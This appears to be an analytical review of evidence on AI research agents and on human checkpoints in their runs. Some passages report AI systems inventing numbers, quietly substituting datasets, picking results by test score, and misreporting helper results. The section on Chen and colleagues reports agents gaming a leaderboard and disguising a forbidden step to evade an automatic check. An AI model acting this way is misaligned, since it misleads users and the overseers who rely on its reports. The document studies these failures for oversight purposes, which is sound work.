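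The script makes Step-by-Step's result hard to explain. Liu and colleagues say each mode received the same input at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step covers every stage, so it should have received all the advice co-pilot mode did, plus input at 17 other stages. Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages "add noise without information". It is unclear how a scripted approval with no content could make a paper worse, though a live person might well stop paying attention after a dozen approvals.

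They also say that the human input in Step-by-Step was mostly approvals and that co-pilot mode had the most targeted interventions. At some points, people may therefore have only approved the work in Step-by-Step but given advice in co-pilot mode. If so, the test compared advice with approval, and its result has little to do with the number of interventions.

Even that number is uncertain. Liu and colleagues list 6 interventions for co-pilot mode and 23 for Step-by-Step in their table, but give 19 and 29 in the text. Co-pilot mode therefore needs about a quarter as many interventions as Step-by-Step by the table's figures, but about two-thirds as many by the text's. Extra pauses when the system was uncertain might account for the higher co-pilot figure, though Liu and colleagues do not explain it.

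Their audit of 20 Full-Auto and Step-by-Step papers suggests that scripted approval is not much like supervision. In all 20, the abstract came before the title, which a person looking at the finished pages would have noticed immediately. In 17, a figure caption had become a section heading, and nine contained stray text from the system's store of lessons. On five topics, the Step-by-Step papers had fewer citations in total than the Full-Auto papers (59 against 94), and one Step-by-Step paper had only two.

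Liu and colleagues also do not say who or what scored the papers in this comparison. In their account of the cross-validation topic, they label the scores of 4.0 and 8.0 "Stage-20", which is AutoResearchClaw's own final quality check. If the other scores also came from this check, the system was grading its own papers. Even if it was not, an AI judge's scores are weak evidence of reliability.

CoPilot, Post-Experiment, Step-by-Step and Gate-Only also had human input at stage 20, which could have affected the mark directly. All four averaged above 5, while Full-Auto and Pre-Experiment, which had no input there, averaged 4.03 and 4.28. Better papers could also explain the higher marks, since CoPilot, Post-Experiment and Step-by-Step had human input on the analysis and the draft. But Gate-Only's only human input after the experiment was at the final check, and it still scored 0.75 points higher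 than Pre-Experiment.

### Early and late input

Liu and colleagues split co-pilot mode in two to find out when input helps, and the two halves seem to address different faults. Input before the experiment affects whether the study is feasible. On one topic, for example, the script cut an oversized plan to something the system could finish. Without later help, though, the system could still claim more than its results supported. Pre-Experiment averaged only 0.25 points higher than Full-Auto.

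Human input after the experiment helps with those claims, because it can bring the conclusions in line with the measurements and add the study's limitations to the paper. Post-Experiment averaged 1.05 points higher than Full-Auto, and Liu and colleagues count some of its papers among the strongest in the test. But four of its ten runs produced no valid paper, and careful wording cannot replace measurements that are missing because an experiment failed.

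The two gains add up to 1.30 points, but co-pilot mode gained 3.24. Liu and colleagues infer that the halves depend on each other, which is plausible because a useful paper needs both a well-designed experiment and an honest report of it. In the invented film-review study, a person reading the analysis might ask whether the order of the reviews had really differed between the two conditions. That could prevent a false conclusion, but answering the study's original question would require a new experiment.

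The size of the extra gain is much less certain than the explanation. Each average comes from six to eight papers, and the averages do not all cover the same topics because the modes failed on different numbers of them.

### The effect on the experiments alone

Liu and colleagues also compared co-pilot mode with Full-Auto on 25 topics, this time grading the code, experiments and analysis instead of a finished paper. They do describe the judges for this comparison. Two AI reviewers graded each result separately and reconsidered any scores that differed by more than 0.2. Human experts graded some of the results by the same rules.

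| Part of the research | Weight | Full-Auto | Co-pilot mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 25% | 0.938 | 0.968 |
| Running the experiments | 25% | 0.562 | 0.578 |
| Analysing the results | 50% | 0.442 | 0.523 |
| Overall | | 0.596 | 0.648 |

The scripted guidance raised the overall score by 0.052, or about 9%. The analysis score accounts for 0.04 of that gain, partly because it makes up half of the overall score. The guidance had almost no effect on whether the experiments ran properly, though this is where one might expect a person who corrects the plan early to help most.

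In the comparison of finished papers, however, co-pilot mode's average score was 80% higher than Full-Auto's. The two percentages come from different scales and topics, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap between them is large. Either most of the improvement was in how the papers presented the research, or the paper scores exaggerate the improvement.

The choice of software affected scores more than human guidance did. With the same underlying model, the template-free AI Scientist scored 0.419 and another automated system, AIDE-ML, scored 0.511. AutoResearchClaw without human input outscored both by more than the guidance added. Liu and colleagues attribute most of their system's advantage to its design.

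### PaperClaw's two papers

*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PaperClaw, a University of Tokyo system that starts from a field of study and develops an idea. Before running any experiments, it fixes the methods to beat, the dataset, the main measure and the target result. It then tests one hypothesis at a time, adding at most two follow-up hypotheses after a positive result. When it judges the evidence sufficient for a paper, it stops testing and writes one. A person can step in at any stage to correct an answer, choose the next hypothesis or ask for a new draft, and the system reruns only the affected stages.

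Ye and colleagues compared a paper that PaperClaw wrote autonomously with one that had human help. Claude scored each paper out of 10 without knowing which system had produced it. Ye and colleagues write that the two tied at 7.0 overall, but their table gives the autonomous paper 6.5. Both papers scored 7.0 for soundness and 7.5 for experimental rigour. The assisted paper was slightly ahead on novelty, 6.2 to 6.0, and clearly ahead only on clarity, 8.0 to 7.1.

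This comparison is weak evidence either way, because the papers were on different topics and came from the developers' own published examples. An easier topic could have raised one score or hidden a real benefit from human help. Still, the comparison did involve a person responding to a draft, and the largest difference was in the writing rather than the research.

Ye and colleagues think people make the most difference when a run stalls. Another autonomous draft had reached only a feasibility check and contained no measured results, and the judge gave it 3.0. A person could probably have rescued the project, but Ye and colleagues do not report anyone doing so. AutoResearchClaw's rule against drafting without usable results would have prevented the paper without human involvement, but it would not have supplied the missing experiment.

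The same judge gave AutoResearchClaw's published example papers 4.3 overall, compared with the 7.27 that co-pilot mode averaged in Liu and colleagues' test. The two scores don't contradict each other, because they cover different papers and may come from different judges. But the gap supports Luo's warning against ranking scores from separate studies together, since the scores may reflect the evaluation procedure more than the research.

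### Earlier evidence

Agent Laboratory, which appeared in January 2025, is one of two older systems that often come up in arguments for human help. According to Liu and colleagues, its developers reported that human participation at each stage improved quality. Luo gives human ratings for 15 papers that the system wrote autonomously. Experimental quality averaged 2.6 out of 5 with GPT-4o, 2.9 with o1-preview and 3.2 with o1-mini. Those scores left plenty of room for a person to help, but much better models have since replaced all three, so any improvement from that period is a poor guide to the value of human help now.

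The 2024 paper on data-to-paper, by Ifargan and colleagues, is more relevant to reliability because it reports major errors rather than review scores. When the research goal was simple, autonomous runs produced papers without major errors in about 80% to 90% of cases. As the goals became more complex, a human co-pilot became critical for accuracy. The percentages are out of date, but the same pattern may well appear with harder goals. It also fits a theoretical argument by Natarajan and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, that the right amount of human intervention depends on how well defined the task is. AutoResearchClaw's ten topics were mostly well-defined comparisons of known methods, so human help might matter more on open questions.

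Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research done largely by AI, required an AI system as first author and asked teams to declare how much people and AI had contributed to the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing. These declarations can show how teams divided the work, but not whether human help improved a paper, because nobody assigned the amount of help at random. Researchers might step in more often on promising projects, which would make intervention look useful, or on projects that were going badly, which would make it look harmful. The declarations also depend on people remembering and honestly reporting what they did.

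### Live researchers checking published work

A large randomised experiment with real people avoids several of these problems, although it tested checking papers rather than writing them. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published study in economics, political science or psychology. A first version, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, came out in January 2025.

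The experiment took place at seven events between February and November 2024 and used 12 studies. Teams had up to seven hours to reproduce selected results from the original data and code, look for errors, and run two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up). Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT without limit. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article or look at its data and code themselves. The available models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

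| Result | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to do so | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

The comparison between AI-assisted and AI-led teams bears most directly on human intervention, since both used the same tool and differed in how far people could use their own judgement. Letting people look at the work raised the rate of successful reproduction by 54 percentage points, too large a difference to be due to chance. The advantage in finding major errors is less certain, because it is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages but not after Brodeur and colleagues adjust for factors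 such as the event, the statistical software and the team's experience.

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors per team as human-only teams, which is a warning for anyone designing a co-pilot system. This difference remains significant after the adjustment. Brodeur and colleagues later held focus groups with 25 participants, in which AI-assisted researchers described handing small tasks to ChatGPT while keeping control of the overall analysis. They felt that the AI had saved them time, but on average they were no faster at reproducing the results. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too heavily on the AI or felt less responsible for the outcome, though the experiment did not test either explanation.

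The results do not carry over directly to AI scientist systems. The teams started from a finished study with working code, so they made none of the decisions about hypotheses and experimental design that supporters of checkpoints consider most important. The AI-led teams were also not fully automated, because people still had to write prompts, upload files and sometimes run ChatGPT's code on their own computers. A current agent can do much of that work itself. Brodeur and colleagues say their results are probably a lower bound on what a more fully developed autonomous system could do, and the models they tested are now old, which is another reason to expect improvement.

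The experiment is more informative about how well people find faults in someone else's analysis, which co-pilot mode requires them to do after the experiments have run. Major errors included wrongly defined variables, badly merged datasets and code that did not match the article, all of which could also occur in a generated paper. On average, the 103 teams missed about 85% of the known errors. AI-led teams missed the largest share, but human-only teams also missed most of them, even though they knew there might be errors and had most of a day to look.

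## What goes wrong when nobody intervenes?

The teams in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment looked for errors in studies done by people. Papers from an unattended AI scientist system can contain the same kinds of error and some less familiar ones, such as an experiment run on data other than what the user supplied. A checkpoint helps only if a person can see the fault at that point in the run, and many faults are visible only briefly or only in the code.

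Most of the available error counts come from systems that ran on models from 2024 and 2025. These counts are good evidence that a fault occurs, but they don't reliably show how often it occurs in current systems.

### Missing sources and invented numbers

The template-based AI Scientist did badly in an early independent test. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran it with GPT-4o on a small program that recommends films. They asked it for ways to make such programs use less energy and gave it two sample ideas. The system added ten more.

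The system labelled all 12 ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known training technique it had proposed itself, and e-fold cross-validation, a sample idea that already appeared in published papers under that name. The system had searched Semantic Scholar for earlier work, but Beel and colleagues think it matched keywords without analysing how the papers related to the idea.

Seven of the experiments ran and led to papers, while coding errors stopped the other five. The papers had a median of five references. Only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later, and the paper on e-fold cross-validation left out the existing work on it. A person who knew the field would have noticed the omission when screening the literature. Anyone else would have been reassured by the lack of a search match and the "novel" label.

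Four of the seven papers also contained incorrect or invented numbers. Seven papers from one template and one dataset are too few to estimate a general error rate, but they illustrate a fault that is hard for people to catch, because an invented accuracy figure looks like a real one in a draft. Catching it requires comparing every number with the log, which software does more reliably than people.

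Jr. AI Scientist, a 2025 system from the University of Tokyo, gets more help at the start, when people give it a published paper with its source files and code. The system looks for a weakness in the paper's method, tries to improve on it and writes up the result. It reuses the paper's bibliography, and software turns its ablation results into tables so the writing agent doesn't have to copy the results. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, the tables greatly reduced copying errors.

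Some generated papers still contained invented results. The developers generated 18 papers, six from each of three published ones. An author who knew the published work read the papers, results and code, and chose the best of each six. In one group, an AI reviewer had given higher scores to papers that the author did not choose, and those papers contained more invented numbers and claims. The author found them, but had expert knowledge and access to all the files, which is more than many supervisors have.

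### Experiments that miss the question

Faults in an experiment are harder to count, because you first have to know what a correct experiment would look like. In September 2025, Luo and colleagues addressed this by designing tests in which each of four faults would leave a visible trace. They ran Agent Laboratory and the template-free AI Scientist without human involvement, mostly with the systems' default models.

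The researchers invented the research problem so that it could not have been in either system's training data. Each example is a row of symbols with different shapes and colours, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is accepted. A rule might accept only rows that have exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Each system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples.

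To test how Agent Laboratory chooses benchmarks, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled their order and asked the system to pick four. Each dataset was listed with a best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it picked the first four datasets on the list. Random picking would select those four about once in 4,845 attempts.

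The AI Scientist named its datasets in 350 of 1,000 research ideas, and 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the list left out previous scores, that share fell to 18%, close to chance. Agent Laboratory's habit is merely careless, but favoring datasets with high previous scores could make a weak method look good. A person approving the experiment plan could have caught either habit by comparing the choice with the full list, but a plan that named only the four chosen datasets would have raised no concern.

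To detect leaks of test data, the researchers flipped some of the labels at random. If 20% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a program that has learned the rule perfectly will score only about 80%. A much higher score suggests that the system used the test labels in training. The researchers ran each system 20 times and found no leaks of this kind.

In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and in four of those five it reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two runs, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed this. Some of The AI Scientist's papers didn't disclose it either.

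A person who approved the plan would not have seen the change, because it was made later, in the code. An accuracy of 100% should have worried anyone reviewing the analysis, since the best previous score was at most 80%. But one of Agent Laboratory's altered runs reported 66% when the ceiling was 70%, which would not have made anyone suspicious.

To test for misuse of measures, Luo and colleagues used two equally reasonable kinds of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower, then checked whether the system reported only the higher one. They found no sign of deliberate misuse. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, even when it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist reported neither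 measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead. Anyone who had asked for both measures could have seen from the draft that one or both were missing.

The clearest fault was selecting results after seeing the test scores. Researchers should choose between methods using training results and separate validation data, not the test set. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects, each with five candidate experiments ranked by their training and validation results. At first the test scores followed the same order. The researchers then reversed the order of the test scores and had each system's own selection step choose again. Each system made 200 choices before the reversal and 200 after it.

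| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing the method with the highest test score inflates the reported result even when all the methods are equally good. Suppose ten methods each have a true accuracy of 80%, and a system tests each on 1,000 examples. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 82% on average, and a paper that reports only that score will show a gain that is due to chance.

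The reversal was artificial, since an experiment that does badly in training and very well in the test would be rare in practice. The result shows that test scores influence which experiment is chosen, but not how much this inflates the results in a typical paper. A person reviewing the analysis would see only the selected experiment unless the software also displayed the rejected ones. Hiding the test scores from the selection step would be simpler.

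Experiments can also drift from the plan when something breaks. In a 2025 trial, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code attempted four research ideas, three of which failed. One project was supposed to build a planner that searches through possible future actions. When its training kept running out of time, the agents replaced the planner with a much simpler standard method. In another project, the agents tested the hypothesis even though the comparison method was performing 95% below its published level. A person who knew the published figure would have stopped that experiment immediately, but only someone who compared the code with the plan would have noticed the change to the planner.

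The fourth idea was that inconsistent answers from a chatbot could reveal an attempt to trick it into breaking its safety rules. Testing this required no training of new models, which made problems easier to fix. The inconsistencies did not reveal such attempts, and the agents investigated why. The Agents4Science conference accepted the resulting paper and 47 others from 254 valid submissions. People had chosen the idea, adjusted the instructions during the run and toned down the paper's claims.

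Beel and colleagues found a simpler failure in the experiment on e-fold cross-validation. The plan was to compare four settings, but the code used the same one throughout. The code also did not rerun the standard method, so the new one appeared better. Reading the plan would not have revealed either mistake.

Besides weak comparisons, the lower-scoring FARS papers drew more criticism for missing related work and for too few checks on whether the result depended on particular settings. Pal and Mueller used a language model to extract these criticisms from the AI reviews, then checked and standardised them by hand. The same paper often had several of these weaknesses. The criticisms and the scores came from the same reviews, so some connection between them was inevitable. Still, a person could prevent these faults at the planning stage, when adding a stronger comparison takes much less work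 than after the experiment.

### Conclusions that outrun the results

Some unsupported conclusions are obvious to any reader, even one without special knowledge. One paper in Beel and colleagues' test claimed its algorithm was energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds. Memory use had gone up, and the paper did not discuss whether the one-second saving could be due to chance.

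Jr. AI Scientist's stopping rule makes its conclusions harder to judge. Once it has a working version of its idea, it keeps modifying the code, for up to 50 attempts, until a version beats the published method. Suppose the changes make no real difference and each version has an even chance of beating that method by luck. At least one of the first five versions would then beat it about 97% of the time. The paper would report a score from an actual run, but readers would not know how many attempts came before it.

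The developers of Jr. AI Scientist submitted papers from an earlier version to Agents4Science, which rejected them. The conference's AI reviewers called the work technically sound but criticised the small improvements, the lack of comparisons with other methods and the shallow explanations of why the changes worked. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, the developers accept these criticisms and concede that some of the improvements may be due to chance and may not carry over to other data. They think people are still needed to supply more original ideas and to choose the methods for comparison. A supervisor could also ask how many versions the system had tried and have the best one tested on new data.

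### What the logs and code reveal

The logs and code helped Luo and colleagues' AI auditor more with some faults than with others. For each fault, the auditor, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The researchers inserted the fault by hand when it occurred too rarely.

| Fault | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
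|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |

A person who approves only the final draft may be no better at detecting problems than the auditor was with the paper alone, although Luo and colleagues did not test people. The logs and code helped the auditor most in detecting leaked data, where the evidence is in the program.

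Even with all the files, the auditor would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. Overall, it caught 78% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a given fault, the auditor would issue about 78 correct warnings and 270 false ones for every 1,000 papers. Someone would have to sort through these warnings, though newer models may do better.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

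A paper could avoid all these faults and still not be worth publishing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "shadow evaluations" to test for this. An agent takes on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote it grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

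The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was whether changing a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could control each of its personality traits separately. The other was how to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when a model becomes less accurate because new data differ from the examples it was given.

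Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with general-purpose software called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the underlying model, separate credit for graphics processors and full internet access. It could start helper agents and have AI reviewers criticize its drafts. People repaired a software fault, extended the original five-day deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Strictly speaking, the runs were not fully automated, but nobody helped with the research itself.

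The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and one of them worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Alarm |
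|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both graders found the data and experiments poorly chosen and the writing hard to follow. In the paper on the alarm, the agent tried a handful of the model's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

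The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and both were impressed by the literature reviews. The agents did worse when they had to decide which ideas to pursue. The agent working on personality traits had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours, having tested only the first of three. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small experiments. It had more than 100 hours left, but it wrote a paper about negative results instead of looking for a seventh approach.

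The agents remained stalled despite criticism. The helper agent that reviewed their drafts never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the AI tools they used, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

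Both runs ended with less than half of the $3,000 budget spent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another negative review. The agents also lost track of simple instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for that.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result, although seven of the 11 collaborators had expected them to pick out favourable results. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent corrected every case before the final draft. When a new test seemed to overturn the negative finding about the alarm, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. GPT-4o is a much weaker model, so the numbers it invented are a poor guide to what goes wrong in work like this.

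A supervisor who checked after five hours, or after 14, would have seen the main problem, an agent abandoning promising ideas because of small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The important decision was whether to continue or change direction, and AutoResearchClaw's co-pilot mode has no fixed checkpoint for that decision. Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether human advice would have rescued the projects. The agents already had sound criticism from AI reviewers and used it badly, so a supervisor might have had to insist on a fresh start rather than just comment.

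### What two cases can show

Two failures are too few to establish a failure rate. If agents succeeded on half of such questions, they would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The low scores and the similar way both runs went wrong are more informative than the number of failures.

Another run gives some reason to think the software was not to blame. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for agents. This agent found a dataset with real changes in it, which the first agent had hardly used. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing the best one or writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues again found no new contribution.

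The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These biases could have lowered the scores, but they do not explain the unused budget or the missed page limit.

A bigger gap is that no person attempted the same task under the same conditions. The original authors had months, and a good researcher with six days might also have written a paper that deserved rejection. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time would have made little difference because the agents did not use the time they had. That argument is convincing about the agents, but it does not show how much worse they did than a person would have in the same six days.

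### A target that software can score

The same underlying model did much better on a different kind of problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten bad behaviours out of other language models. These included deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

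Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes. Separate software then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks, using this formula for each:

improvement = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5 because it closes half the gap to a perfect score. The software combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that failed to improve on just one benchmark got zero overall. The software also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents shared their results on a leaderboard and built on one another's code.

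The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. For each behaviour, the top method on the leaderboard also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvements were partial. On sycophancy, for instance, Chen and colleagues report closing 23% of the gap in one run and 29% in another.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' best method was picked from about 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised its score.

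In another test, they started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. On problems like these, having an expert choose the starting hypothesis seems to add little, which counts against a fixed checkpoint at that stage.

The Anthropic agents had a measurable target, which is the most obvious difference from the shadow evaluations and probably the most important. An agent that gets a score after every half-hour of training can recover from a bad idea without much judgement, while one that has to decide for itself what would count as an answer can go wrong for days. But the Anthropic agents also had purpose-built software, cheap experiments and colleagues to learn from, and they did not have to write a paper that experts would find worth reading. Nobody appears to have tested the effect of changing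 only the target.

The alarm project would be a good place to try giving the agent a score to improve, because its question is partly measurable. The agent proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones. If someone had fixed a set of real examples in advance and told the agent to raise the detector's score on them, it might have kept searching instead of writing up a failure. However, part of the original question was why the method should work for this kind of model in particular, and a score would not answer that.

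A target alone does not guarantee real improvement, as Jr. AI Scientist's small and possibly lucky gains show. It also gives agents an opportunity to cheat. Chen and colleagues had another AI system search the full records of 1,601 attempts, and it confirmed cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the automatic check. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

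A person looking at the leaderboard could not have told a lucky repeat from a real improvement. People made their most important contribution before the run began, when they chose the behaviours, benchmarks and rules. When Chen and colleagues had agents work towards a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, and a supervisor watching the score rise would have had no reason to stop the run.

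## Do review scores measure reliability?

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the people who graded the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions, but few generated papers get such well-prepared readers. Most claims for full automation, like most claims for human help, rest on scores from automated reviewers or on acceptance by peer reviewers. These scores and decisions are evidence of reliability only if papers with invented numbers or unsound experiments tend to do worse.

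### How reviewers reach a verdict

At a machine learning conference, several researchers read and score each paper. A senior researcher, the area chair, then weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. Reviewers rarely rerun experiments, even when the authors supply the code. The AI Scientist's arithmetic paper had an overlap between its training and test data that was visible only in the code, and the workshop reviewers apparently missed it.

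The AI Scientist's automated reviewer copies this procedure. According to Yamada and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini reads the paper's PDF along with the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. It lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper for soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score and votes to accept or reject. It does this five times, and then a model acting as area chair combines the five reviews into one decision.

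ScholarPeer, the Google reviewer that ScientistTwo used, also searches the literature. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that summarise a paper's claims, write a short history of its field and look for competing methods it omits. Other agents ask sceptical questions about the paper and answer them from the literature or the paper's own evidence. This can expose a missing comparison or a fault that the paper describes, such as training on validation data.

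Neither program runs the experiments. Either could confirm that the conclusion of the invented film-review paper fits the two accuracies, and ScholarPeer could also find the related work. But neither could detect the line of code that shuffled the reviews.

### Checking an automated reviewer against human decisions

Yamada and colleagues tested their reviewer on human-written papers submitted to ICLR, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

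Suppose a conference accepts 30 of 100 papers. A program that rejects everything agrees with 70 of the 100 decisions, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the average of 0% on the accepted papers and 100% on the rejected ones. A program that accepts 24 of the 30 accepted papers (80%) and rejects 42 of the 70 rejected papers (60%) agrees with fewer decisions, 66, but its balanced accuracy is 70%.

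The AI Scientist's reviewer scored 69% when tested against the decisions on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. Some of those decisions might have been in the underlying model's training data, so the team also tested the reviewer on papers from 2025, after that data ended, and it scored 66%. The margins of error are three to four points, so the drop could be due to chance.

Yamada and colleagues describe their AI reviewer as performing on par with people. They compared it with an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two separate committees reviewed about 10% of submissions. The second committee's decisions predicted the first's with a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as the AI reviewer's. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the papers came from different conferences.

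| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accepted papers it rejected | Rejected papers it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 17% | 45% |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The last two rows have the same balanced accuracy but opposite errors. The human committee rejected many papers that the other committee accepted, while the program accepted about half of the papers that people had rejected. When screening many generated papers, accepting bad ones is the worse error. If 10 of 100 papers deserved acceptance, the program would accept about 55 at its 2025 error rates, including 8 that deserved it. At the human committee's error rates, about 20 would be accepted, including 5 that deserved it.

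Language models did less well in other comparisons with human reviewers. The benchmark paper *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites Liang and colleagues (2024), who found that the models' reviews overlap with human ones by 30–40%. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025), language models reviewed all 290 submissions to a 2024 conference on wireless computing. The papers they accepted had an average similarity of 38.6% to the papers people accepted.

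### From human papers to generated ones

Even if an automated reviewer agreed perfectly with human decisions on human-written papers, it might not do so on generated ones. In human work, careful writing and careful experiments probably tend to go together, so a reviewer who cannot see the code can treat careful writing as a sign of careful experiments. But a language model can write a polished account of an experiment that failed or never took place. Tests on human-written papers also include few of the faults peculiar to generated ones, such as a program that replaces the dataset without reporting it.

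The AI Scientist's reviewer could score generated papers too high or too low. It rejected all three of the team's workshop papers by the conference standard, so it may be harsher on generated papers than its record with human-written papers suggests.

At Agents4Science, the conference for AI-led research, AI reviewers given the same instructions produced very different average scores. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the organisers first adjusted the instructions on human ICLR papers until the AI scores tracked human ones as closely as possible. Three models then used these instructions to score 253 submissions from 1 to 6. The average was 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

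A human expert also scored each of the 79 papers with the highest AI scores. GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73, which is more than half the range of the scale. Choosing papers by their AI scores tends to exaggerate a generous reviewer's error, but probably not by enough to explain the size of Gemini's error. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that its experiments were unfinished or that it reported only the favourable results.

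The organisers used a separate program to check references rather than relying on the reviewers. It searched the web for every cited work and flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in about 56% of submissions.

### Two verdicts on the same manuscripts

PaperOrchestra shows how much acceptance rates depend on the choice of reviewer. Song and colleagues had both ScholarPeer and The AI Scientist's reviewer judge 100 manuscripts per conference from their benchmark. These are the shares each reviewer would have accepted.

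| Source of the manuscript | ScholarPeer, CVPR | ScholarPeer, ICLR | AI Scientist's reviewer, CVPR | AI Scientist's reviewer, ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 86% | 94% | 71% | 63% |
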